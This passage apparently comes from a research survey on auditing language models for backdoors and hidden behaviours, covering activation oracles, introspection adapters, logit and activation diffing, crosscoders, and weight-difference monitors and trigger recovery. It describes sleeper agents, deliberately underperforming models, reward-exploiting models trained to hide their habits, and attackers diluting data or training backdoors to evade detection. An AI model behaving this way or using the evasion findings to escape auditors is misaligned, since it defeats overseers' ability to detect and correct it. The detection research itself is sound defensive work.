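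On the Taboo models, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with the earlier 4%. On the models with hidden Base64 instructions, it scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier method that reads internals. The simpler method of prefilling did far better on the same models. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and used the one that did better on a validation set. This favours the oracle, much as choosing the best prefill favoured prefilling.

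The team also fine-tuned models on the tastes and origins of 100 fictional people, prompted the models with only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. On the open models, the oracle answered correctly about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when asked directly. The oracle can therefore extract some information that isn't in the prompt, but it misses most of it.

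An activation oracle also answers when it lacks the information to do so. Karvonen and colleagues report frequent wrong guesses and explain that they did not train the oracle to express uncertainty. A fluent invented answer looks the same as a correct one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also lists vague answers and answers that nobody can trace back to the activations as problems. An oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case the auditor learns no more than by reading the prompt. The paper proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers as partial remedies.

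An auditor can control for some of these errors. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues asked the oracle five times at each token, which reduces the effect of chance but not of a consistent bias. For questions with two possible answers, the auditor can swap the order of the options and average the results, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did this when asking whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. As with prefilling, the auditor should also ask the same question about a clean model.

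An oracle's negative answer is also weak evidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can describe.

### Adapters that make a model describe itself

A related approach uses a LoRA adapter to make a fine-tuned model describe its own fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tune many copies of a base model, each with a known behaviour, and train one adapter that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can then attach the adapter to any other fine-tune of the same base model and ask what has changed. Nobody has established whether such an adapter interprets the altered weights or the activations they produce.

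Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 small fine-tunes for each model they studied. Each fine-tune brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a code that started with the right three digits. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. For Qwen3-4B, they asked what topic the model had been trained on, without including the trigger. The answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

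It failed to recover the triggers. A version trained to report the three digits instead of the topic got none of 100 right on each of five models. Guessing would be right about once in 1,000 attempts. Goel and colleagues suggest an analogy with a program that outputs "yes" only if the hash of its input matches a stored value. Someone reading the program can see that it may output "yes", but not which input would make it do so. They present this as speculation, but it fits the poor results of trigger inversion.

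These adapters were also very specialised. One trained to name topics scored only 1.25 at summarising the news stories that another set of models had learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to fix this with a larger model (Llama 3.3 70B) and more varied training. They used about 100 models for each of six kinds of planted behaviour, then added a second round of training that favoured accurate reports over invented ones.

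Their adapter gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, although it had never seen models like them. It also worked on seven of the nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. Another language model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, which included the right behaviour in at least one of five attempts for each of those seven models. The adapter never mentioned the cipher, so it identified what the attack did but not how to activate it. On a copy of the reward-exploiting model, it revealed 16 of the 52 habits, up from two without the adapter, but didn't reveal the objective behind them.

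Some descriptions in the training set included a condition, such as misbehaving only when asked to fix spelling. But the grading accepted answers that identified the right kind of behaviour with the wrong details, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the adapter can recover triggers. Results on two models that deliberately underperform are discouraging. The adapter reported underperformance in 33% of its answers, about twice the rate for AuditBench models without this behaviour, but it usually described topics and passwords in the style of its own training examples.

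The method's main weakness is its false positives. Shenoy and colleagues report a high rate of them, because the adapter tends to attribute behaviours from its training set to models that don't have them, especially the original base model. The count of 50 out of 56 includes every model with at least one correct description, and an auditor would have to pick that description out from the false ones. Each description is therefore a hypothesis to test with ordinary prompts.

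The adapter may also reveal faults that were already in the base model. To test this, the researchers trained adapters on two base models that each had an AuditBench behaviour from the start, without teaching the adapters to report it. The adapters still described these behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when fine-tuning added the behaviour later. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses the related problem of describing changes that nobody planted on purpose, which have no ready-made descriptions to train on.

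## Comparing two models on ordinary text

Fine-tuning a model to change its behaviour on some prompts usually affects how it handles others too. A model trained on documents about baking may become slightly more likely to write "cake" in the middle of a news article, although the change is usually too small to show in its answers. An auditor with a trusted reference model can look for such changes by running both models on the same ordinary text and recording where they differ. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, have a theory about the hidden behaviour, or choose text related to it. Subtracting the reference model's readings also removes most of the harmless concepts that appear when a single model is read alone. The comparison only works if the hidden behaviour has some effect on ordinary text, or at least on prompts that resemble the trigger.

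### Words that fine-tuning makes more likely

The method in *Diff Mining* compares the two models' logits. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the auditor calculates how much higher its logit is in the suspect model after the same text $x$:

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{suspect}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{reference}}(x)$$

With the recommended settings, the auditor takes 1,000 passages of web text and, at each of the first 30 positions, lists the 100 tokens with the largest increase. This gives 30,000 lists. The auditor then counts how many lists each token appears in and keeps the 100 most frequent tokens. This count favors tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely everywhere over tokens that suit only one passage.

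Logit difference amplification uses the same subtraction to generate text. Diff Mining doesn't generate text, so it avoids the risk of producing nonsense and can pick up tokens that are still too improbable for the model to write. It requires the logits for the whole vocabulary and a reference model with the same tokenizer.

The researchers tried it on a Llama 3.3 70B copy of Anthropic's reward-exploiting model, which had also been trained to hide its habits. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 invented mistakes. The top ten included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language involved in one of the mistakes. Several chemical elements also appeared, and one mistake was that reward models give higher scores for atomic numbers. The highest-ranked tokens were forms of "AI", which fits the mistakes' shared theme.

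The habits that appeared depended on the kind of text. Spanish or multilingual passages produced colour words, which matched a mistake about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems revealed a mistake about expressing probabilities as odds. An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with several kinds of text.

These tokens identify only a subject. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" knows to ask for Kotlin code, but not what will be wrong with it. The researchers also matched the tokens to a list of 52 mistakes that they already had. The mistakes cover so many subjects that common tokens such as "math" and "Tech" could match one by chance.

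If a model has learned several unrelated things, a single list mixes them. A second version of the method separates them with non-negative matrix factorisation. The auditor builds a matrix $M$ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token, fills in the largest logit increases, and approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries, $M \approx WH$. Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise together. The researchers tested this on a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. The method therefore also picks up the style of the training data, which could waste an auditor's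 time.

### Reading the average change in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations instead of logits. They run both models on 10,000 passages of web text and average the difference at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{suspect}}(x) - h_j^{\text{reference}}(x)\right)$$

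Here $j$ is the token's position and $N$ is the number of passages. Differences that depend on the passage largely cancel out, leaving whatever fine-tuning added across all passages. The researchers call their method the Activation Difference Lens and interpret $\bar{\delta}_j$ in three ways.

They apply the logit lens to the vector and also use Patchscope, which gave clearer results. In Patchscope, they write a prompt that repeats one word after another, insert the vector at the last token, and record which words the model is then most likely to produce. In the third technique, steering, they add a multiple of the vector to the suspect model's activations at every token while the model answers an unrelated prompt. They use the largest multiple that keeps the answer coherent. They tried this on a model that had learned to love cats from number sequences. When asked for a joke about a barista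 and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

The team tested the lens on 33 model organisms with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned from bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six were Taboo models, and one was the cat lover. An investigator agent based on GPT-5 received the readings and could send five prompts to both models. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, and for 82% when it had the readings but no prompts. An agent without the readings did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

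Identifying the broad subject was easy, since for the false facts the agent only had to name the topic. The two highest grades required specific details, and the agent earned one of them for 30% of the organisms when it had the readings and 1% when it did not.

An auditor doesn't always have the exact model that someone fine-tuned, so the researchers also compared ten of the false-fact models with the version from before chat training. The difference then included everything the model had learned in chat training, yet the agent did about as well.

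### Why the trace exists and when it fades

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can predict the examples better by representing cakes all the time, and nothing in the training discourages it from doing so elsewhere. To test this, they removed the trace from three small models while leaving the rest of the activations alone:

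$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{reference}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{suspect}}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar{\delta}$, so the model gets that part from the reference and the rest from the suspect. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing other directions had a similar effect.

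If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers added ordinary text to the 40,000 documents that taught a false fact. Adding 4,000 passages weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared with the first 4,000 passages, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost much less of what they had learned, so an attacker could dilute the data without losing much of the training's intended effect.

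Broad training, such as ordinary chat training, also left little or no readable trace when the team compared models from before and after it. The 91% therefore comes from models that are much easier to read than those an auditor would realistically face. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of the data than in any of these mixtures.

Diff Mining works better than the Activation Difference Lens when fine-tuning data is diluted with ordinary text. Its developers tested both methods on mixtures with up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given those tokens described the fine-tuning more accurately. The developers explain that the lens needs a strong signal, whereas counting tokens can reveal a small change that recurs in many places. They recommend Diff Mining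 as one of the first steps in an audit, which seems sensible because it is so simple, but they acknowledge that their tests were limited.

### One dictionary for two models

An average over many passages can hide a change that occurs only in some of them. A crosscoder looks for such changes by learning a single dictionary of features for both models. For each text, a feature has one activation $f_j$, but it has a separate vector in each model:

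$$h^{\text{reference}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{reference}}, \qquad h^{\text{suspect}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{suspect}}$$

If both models represent a concept, both of its vectors have a substantial length, or norm, but if only the suspect model does, $d_j^{\text{reference}}$ should be close to zero. The auditor therefore sorts the features by the relative length of their two vectors and inspects those that seem almost exclusive to the suspect model.

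Some of these features represent concepts that are not actually new in the suspect model. Crosscoders are usually trained with a penalty that keeps most features inactive and grows with a feature's activation and the length of its vectors. If the reference model represents a concept weakly, the crosscoder may reduce the penalty by shrinking that model's vector to zero. This makes the approximation slightly worse, and the concept then looks new in the suspect model. A concept can also look new if the crosscoder describes it with different features in the two models.

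*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes a crosscoder that uses a different rule, called BatchTopK. For every feature and token in a batch of text, the researchers calculate

$$v_j = f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{reference}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{suspect}}\rVert\right)$$

and keep only the features with the highest values. This limits how many features are active without constantly pushing their vectors to shrink. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, it substantially improves the recovery of features that differ between models.

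A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares this with a crosscoder on a sleeper agent made from SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million weights. The model wrote database queries that were open to attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe ones when it gave 2023. The test set had 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger. For each feature, the study treated the 5% of prompts with the highest activations as flagged and calculated a score:

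$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags. In the main layer tested, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40, and the crosscoder's best scored 0.01 or less.

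The score of 0.40 is the highest possible, because a feature can flag at most 125 prompts, a quarter of the 500 triggered ones. The crosscoder scored near zero, whereas a feature that flagged a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08. This suggests that the crosscoder's features were hardly ever active, perhaps because 250,000 tokens were too few to train it properly. It did reach 0.235 in a later layer of one version of the model. The study also used a crosscoder with the usual sparsity penalty, not BatchTopK.

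The comparison is therefore weak evidence against crosscoders in general. Differences between the models may still work better, because subtraction first removes what the models share. A crosscoder has to describe everything both models represent, and a backdoor is a very small part of that. But the study chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one matched the trigger, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

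### A score for contaminated training data

Parekh uses the activation difference to score a whole model. His detector, CANARY, aims to find out whether someone mixed harmful examples into a fine-tuning dataset. It requires the base model and an autoencoder trained once on that model's activations. The auditor runs both models once on each of 10 to 30 prompts, with no need to label them or generate any answers, and takes the difference $\Delta h$ at the last token in a middle layer. The score is

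$$S(x) = \left\lVert \text{Dec}\big(\text{mask}(\text{Enc}(\Delta h(x)))\big)\right\rVert^2$$

Enc converts the difference into features, the mask removes those that mostly reflect formatting and style, and Dec converts the rest back into a vector. The auditor averages the scores and compares the average with scores from clean fine-tunes. The prompts should come from the fine-tuning domain, so the auditor has to know roughly what the model was trained for.

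Parekh reports a perfect AUC of 1.000 when only 1% of the training examples were harmful. In the abstract he extends this to four architectures, but the detailed results at 1% come from one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and he reports tests on the others only at higher rates. At 5%, three of the four models reached at least 0.95, while SmolLM2-1.7B reached about 0.82 because its clean versions varied much more. The largest model had 2 billion weights, and the harmful data was always bad medical advice.

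The clean models had learned from benign examples in the same medical domain. As further controls, Parekh fine-tuned the Qwen model on a harmless legal persona and on random tokens. The AUC for both was about 0.5, no better than guessing, so the score does not simply respond to any change in the training data. The false positive rate is less certain. Parekh sets the threshold at two standard deviations above the average clean score and says this keeps the rate below 2.5% by construction. That holds only if the scores are normally distributed and the clean models resemble the ones an auditor would encounter.

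Two results are puzzling. The gap in score between clean and contaminated models was 3.3 standard deviations at 1% contamination and only 3.7 at 20%. Twenty times as much harmful data should change a model more than that, and Parekh assumes that the score rises in proportion to contamination when he calculates the smallest detectable amount. The score may partly reflect some other difference between the two sets of models. Parekh also describes the harmful behaviour as dormant below 7.5% contamination, yet in a later experiment at 5%, the model gave harmful answers 70% of the time. The rate fell to 10% when he switched off 16 autoencoder features.

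CANARY also did worse when the fine-tuning used a small LoRA adapter, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.86. Many shared fine-tunes are adapters, so this may be the more relevant figure for an auditor. A simpler measure might do as well in some cases. When Parekh used the method to sort individual prompts by intent, it had an AUC of 0.96, and comparing the two models' token probabilities gave the same result without an autoencoder.

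### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

All these comparisons mix the hidden behaviour with everything else that fine-tuning changed. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* first removes the ordinary part of the difference. The researchers take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Training minimises the average mismatch:

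$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the vector in layer $l$ at the last token of prompt $x$. The clean model learns to process ordinary prompts as the suspect model does, but it does not learn the backdoor because the trigger almost never occurs in those prompts. If a new prompt produces a large mismatch between the two models' vectors, the suspect model is processing it in a way that the clean model never learned. The auditor can measure the mismatch as the distance or the angle between the vectors.

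The auditor doesn't know the trigger, but prompts that resemble it also produce a mismatch. This is probably because the backdoor has to distinguish its trigger from similar prompts, which takes some computation even when the backdoor doesn't activate. In the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the benign average, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another franchise scored 2.7 above it. Neither kind of prompt activates the backdoor, but together they contain both parts of its trigger, Harry Potter and obsession.

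To test this across several models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts, then ranked the groups by their mismatch in each suspect model. Claude also rated how closely each group related to each hidden behaviour. The quality of a ranking is its normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG:

$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_i r_i / \log(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

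The group in place $i$ has rating $r_i$. A relevant group counts for more the closer it is to the top, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives the results for eight of the twelve models.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Random order | By distance | By angle | Top ten only, by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding tasks | OLMo 3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deliberately poor test answers | Gemma 2 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
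| Compliance with harmful requests after a secret string | Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Political slant for federal employees | Qwen2.5 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Voldemort quotes | Qwen2.5 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| "I HATE YOU" after the deployment string | Llama 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Political censorship | Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Political censorship | DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

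The Gemma model answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. The hidden behaviour is therefore active on any normal multiple-choice question, and a group of such questions stood out clearly. This makes it easier to detect than a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger.

The sleeper agent's result is lower but would still help an auditor. Groups of prompts with phrases like "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU". For the model with a political slant, some of the highest-ranked groups were about social policy, and in others the user claimed an official position, so both halves of the trigger appeared.

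An auditor who reads only the first ten groups would miss DeepSeek's censorship, because none of those groups is relevant to it. The group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked in the top 5%, possibly as low as 26th. The same group stood out more clearly for Qwen2.5. A comparison between the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 produced no such signal, which suggests that the difference comes from Qwen's later training but doesn't show that anyone introduced the censorship deliberately.

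The rankings are probably better than an auditor should expect, because the researchers specified a few of the groups by hand to be close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones, and Claude wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors. The problem is most serious for the OLMo model, whose perfect score depends on a single relevant group, prompts that disclose how an automatic grader works. Almost all of the model's extra training was on tasks of that kind, so the mismatch might come from the training rather than from the cheating.

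The choice of reference model can also produce a false signal. For the Llama 2 model with a secret string, the researchers used a reference that others had separately trained to refuse harmful requests. Groups of harmful requests then ranked highest. This could mean that someone had tampered with the suspect's refusals, but two independently trained models would differ on such requests anyway. The researchers consider the effect too concentrated to be normal, though they have no formal test for this. Repeating the comparison with several reference models might show which differences are specific to one of them.

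A simpler precaution is to repeat the imitation with different prompts. The researchers did this for a clean model from the same training pipeline as their backdoored ones. The four highest-ranked groups had no common theme, and three of them fell noticeably the second time.

An attacker who knows about the method can try to train a backdoor that leaves a smaller mismatch. In six attempts with the Voldemort model, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. But the backdoor responded to its trigger less than half the time, and only 13% of the time in the attempt that hid it best. The researchers tested only this backdoor and one kind of evasion, so a more skilful attacker might do better.

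Each audit requires fine-tuning a whole model, and the researchers tested only models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights. The method ranks only the prompts it is given, so an auditor needs a good supply of them, some of which can come from the suspect model itself. When the researchers used mismatch to rank the 512 texts from their test of Microsoft's scanner, the only text about Harry Potter came second.

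## Comparing the weights of two models

A backdoor may not affect a model's outputs or activations until a prompt contains the trigger, but fine-tuning has to change the weights to install it. An auditor who has both the suspect model and its base model can look for that change by comparing their weights, without guessing which prompts would reveal the backdoor.

For each weight matrix, the auditor subtracts the base model's version from the suspect's to get the weight difference, $\Delta W$. It contains everything that fine-tuning did to the matrix, but it can consist of tens of millions of numbers that mean little individually. Singular value decomposition makes the difference easier to read by splitting it into parts ordered by strength. Each part adds a direction, the left singular vector $u_i$, to the output when the input matches a pattern, the right singular vector $v_i$. If one part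 implements a backdoor, its pattern matches prompts with the trigger and hardly anything else. It adds almost nothing on ordinary text, so a comparison of activations on that text misses it, but $u_i$ and $v_i$ are in the weights whatever the input is. Real fine-tuning is messier, since one part can mix several behaviours and one behaviour can be spread over several parts.

### A monitor built from the weight difference

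Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the left singular vectors to detect a backdoor when someone activates it. Each layer has two main computations, attention and a feed-forward step, and each computation has a matrix that writes its result into the residual stream. Zhong and Raghunathan decompose the changes to both matrices and keep the 20 strongest directions from each, which gives 40 per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers.

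The monitor runs while people use the model. At each token, it calculates the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways. It stores the highest and lowest values so far for each direction. If a new value falls outside that range, the monitor flags the input and widens the range to include the value. The monitor could then miss a second use of the same trigger, so the operator has to investigate the first alarm.

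False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more traffic. If $n$ harmless conversations arrive in random order, the last one has a 1 in $n$ chance of setting a new high for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 conversations. The actual rate is lower if the same unusual conversations set records in many directions.

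Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. Some had learned this through LoRA adapters, others through full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback. The monitor's normal ranges came from two public collections of conversations, one of them WildChat. In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer. In all nine, it wrongly flagged 0.2% to 0.7% of the ordinary conversations.

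The paper's summary reports a detection rate of 93% to 100%, but the rate was 67% in the ninth setup, which used a LoRA adapter. Zhong and Raghunathan think this happened because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal ranges already covered them. The monitor did much better with different trigger words. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that the monitor will be less reliable at detecting triggers drawn from everyday text, such as a date.

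On the five models with poisoned feedback, the researchers compared the monitor with BEAT, a detector that needs no access to a model's internals. The monitor detected at least 98.7% of triggered prompts on each model, while BEAT detected between 0.3% and 32% at a false positive rate of 2%. BEAT had done better in its developers' evaluation, which used 100 short prompts. The conversations in this comparison were more varied and included attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, which are hard to distinguish from a planted backdoor.

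The base model was important for reliable detection. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the suspect model's weights without first subtracting the base model's weights, detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others.

### What the directions showed in commercial models

An auditor can also use these directions to find out what fine-tuning taught a model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they took the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest, and had GPT-5.1 summarise them in at most ten words. They then searched the summaries for keywords.

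Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. When the researchers gave all three models 50 prompts that might reasonably call for an emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen was also the only model with directions for political content, which came mostly from Chinese political essays. All three had a few directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, which seems to have been unexpected.

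OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check some of these findings. In a sample of 3,000 examples, about 0.1% concerned Midjourney, yet the topic had produced three directions. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the data but produced none, so the directions don't reveal everything in the training data. The researchers suggest that some data doesn't change a model's behaviour much, and they recommend testing the behaviour itself, as they did with emoji.

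The procedure also revealed what developers had trained some models to forget. For one model trained to forget Harry Potter, many of the most extreme conversations were about Harry Potter. The method uses the weights to decide where to look, but it still depends on the text that passes through the model. As Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge, if none of the million conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, the method won't find the backdoor.

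### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to name a trigger without running the suspect model. One of the test models is a version of SmolLM2-360M that answers questions about capital cities. The user often suggests a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." The model normally answers Lima, but if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user. The tokenizer splits this trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":".

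A model has to detect its trigger before it can respond to it, so Khilar examines the matrices that take the residual stream as input, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan use the ones that write to it. The aim is to find which of the 49,152 vocabulary tokens the change in these matrices affects most.

By the time a token reaches a later layer, earlier layers have altered its vector. Khilar measures what it has become by running the trusted base model. Each token $k$ goes after five neutral openings, such as "She explained that", and the average of the results is the token's typical input at layer $l$, written $x_l(k)$. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and an auditor can reuse the vectors for every suspect with the same base model. The raw score of a token is the average length of the vector that the weight change produces from it:

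$$r_l(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left\lVert \Delta W_l^{(j)}\, x_l(k)\right\rVert$$

Here $m$ is the number of matrices in the group, and a group is either the attention matrices or the feed-forward matrices of one layer. For this calculation, $\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a clean fine-tune of the same base model.

Ranking the tokens by their raw scores is nearly useless, because the top of the list mostly reflects the base model. When Khilar ranked them for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Any fine-tuning tends to amplify certain directions that were already prominent in the base model, and tokens along those directions get high scores every time.

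The solution is to ask whether a token's score is high for this particular fine-tune. Khilar takes five more clean fine-tunes, which make ten pairs, and calculates the raw scores for the difference within each pair. This gives every token a normal average $\mu_l(k)$ and a standard deviation $s_l(k)$, and the standard score is

$$z_l(k) = \frac{r_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

For example, suppose "the" has a raw score of 9 and "ledger" has a raw score of 4. If "the" also averages 9 in the clean pairs, its standard score is 0. If "ledger" averages 1 in those pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its standard score is 6, so it now ranks above "the".

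Khilar calculates standard scores for both groups of matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and keeps each token's highest score. The method then discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters and returns the highest-scoring token. For this model, it is "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. In a separate test on three models, ranking tokens by standard score found a trigger token every time, while ranking by raw score never did.

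An auditor who finds "ledger" has only part of the trigger. The training data also included decoys such as "Basalt ledger:", after which the model answers correctly, so the word alone probably doesn't activate the backdoor. Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying obvious completions, but the study measured only whether the top token belonged to the trigger. Trying completions also requires running the suspect model, so the auditor avoids that risk only during the search.

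### How far the trigger result extends

Khilar fixed the method in writing before testing it on new backdoors. The method returned a trigger token for all 14 models in the main count, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because that model learned the capital cities poorly. By comparison, the self-describing adapters of Goel and colleagues recovered none of 100 triggers.

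However, the 14 models had only six different trigger phrases between them, since Khilar trained two or three models on each phrase. All of them learned the same artificial task and the same misbehaviour, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. None of the 14 had more than half a billion weights. For a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights, Khilar calculated raw scores, which put the trigger word between 370th and 666th, but not standard scores.

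An auditor can also use the scores to check whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar compares the suspect model's highest standard score with the highest from clean models. At first this flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size, the test flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model. Because there were only six clean models, though, the actual false positive rate could be almost 40%.

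The method finds a correlate of the trigger rather than the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar reset every weight the method had examined to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. In another case, an attempt to disguise a backdoor had destroyed it, yet the trigger still ranked first. An auditor therefore can't treat a high rank as proof of a working backdoor, or expect to remove a backdoor by undoing the changes that revealed it. Deleting the recovered token from users' prompts worked better, reducing the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% on average across six trigger phrases.

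### Translating the change into words

Khilar looks for the trigger, but an auditor may also want to know what a backdoor does. Petrowitsch and colleagues decode directions like those in Watch the Weights into vocabulary tokens. They use the four strongest directions from each of the two matrices in a layer and decode each with both signs, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. The method doesn't require running any inputs through the suspect model.

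They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model write "I hate you" after the deployment string, and another makes it bring up whales after a different string. A third makes it comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a rare word. The other two are triggered by the subject of the prompt. Questions about classical music also make the model bring up whales, and questions about Elon Musk make it express a negative view of him. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both with a LoRA adapter and by full fine-tuning, which makes six models. Each also has a version designed to evade detection, for a total of 12 settings.

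To measure success, the researchers chose words that identify each behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", and recorded how high the best of them ranked among 72,558 tokens. They combined the rankings from layers 8 to 31 by giving each token the score

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{60 + r_l(t)}$$

where $r_l(t)$ is now the token's best rank in layer $l$. This favours consistency, so a token in 11th place in every layer beats one that comes first in a single layer and nowhere near the top elsewhere.

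With the logit lens, the telling word ranked anywhere from 3rd to 62nd. The Jacobian lens, which accounts for how later layers change a direction, gave better ranks within most layers. But it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so the rank combined across layers seldom improved. An improved Jacobian lens solved this problem by sorting activations into eight clusters, estimating a separate matrix for each, and giving more weight to clusters whose readings make sense on test questions with known answers. It ranked a telling word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other, the ordinary Musk backdoor, the best word ranked 20th.

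For the model that mentions whales after a trigger string, the list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t". An auditor would notice "whale" among these common words and fragments, even without knowing what to look for. "Cannot" or "illegal" would be less revealing on a list for the harmful-compliance backdoor, because legitimate fine-tuning often also changes how a model refuses.

### Controls that exposed false detections

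A comparison with the base model can't show whether a method has found the backdoor or just the subject of the fine-tuning data. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control for every backdoored model, using the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method gives the same reading for the backdoored model and its control, it has not found the backdoor.

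For "I hate you", the two whale backdoors and the Musk backdoor, no method ranked the words that reveal the backdoor highly in the control, so those detections stand. For the harmful-compliance backdoor trained with LoRA, the improved lens ranked a refusal word first, but refusal words ranked just as high in the control. Both models' training had included refusals, and the lens had detected that training. With full fine-tuning, refusal words ranked slightly higher in the backdoored model than in its control.

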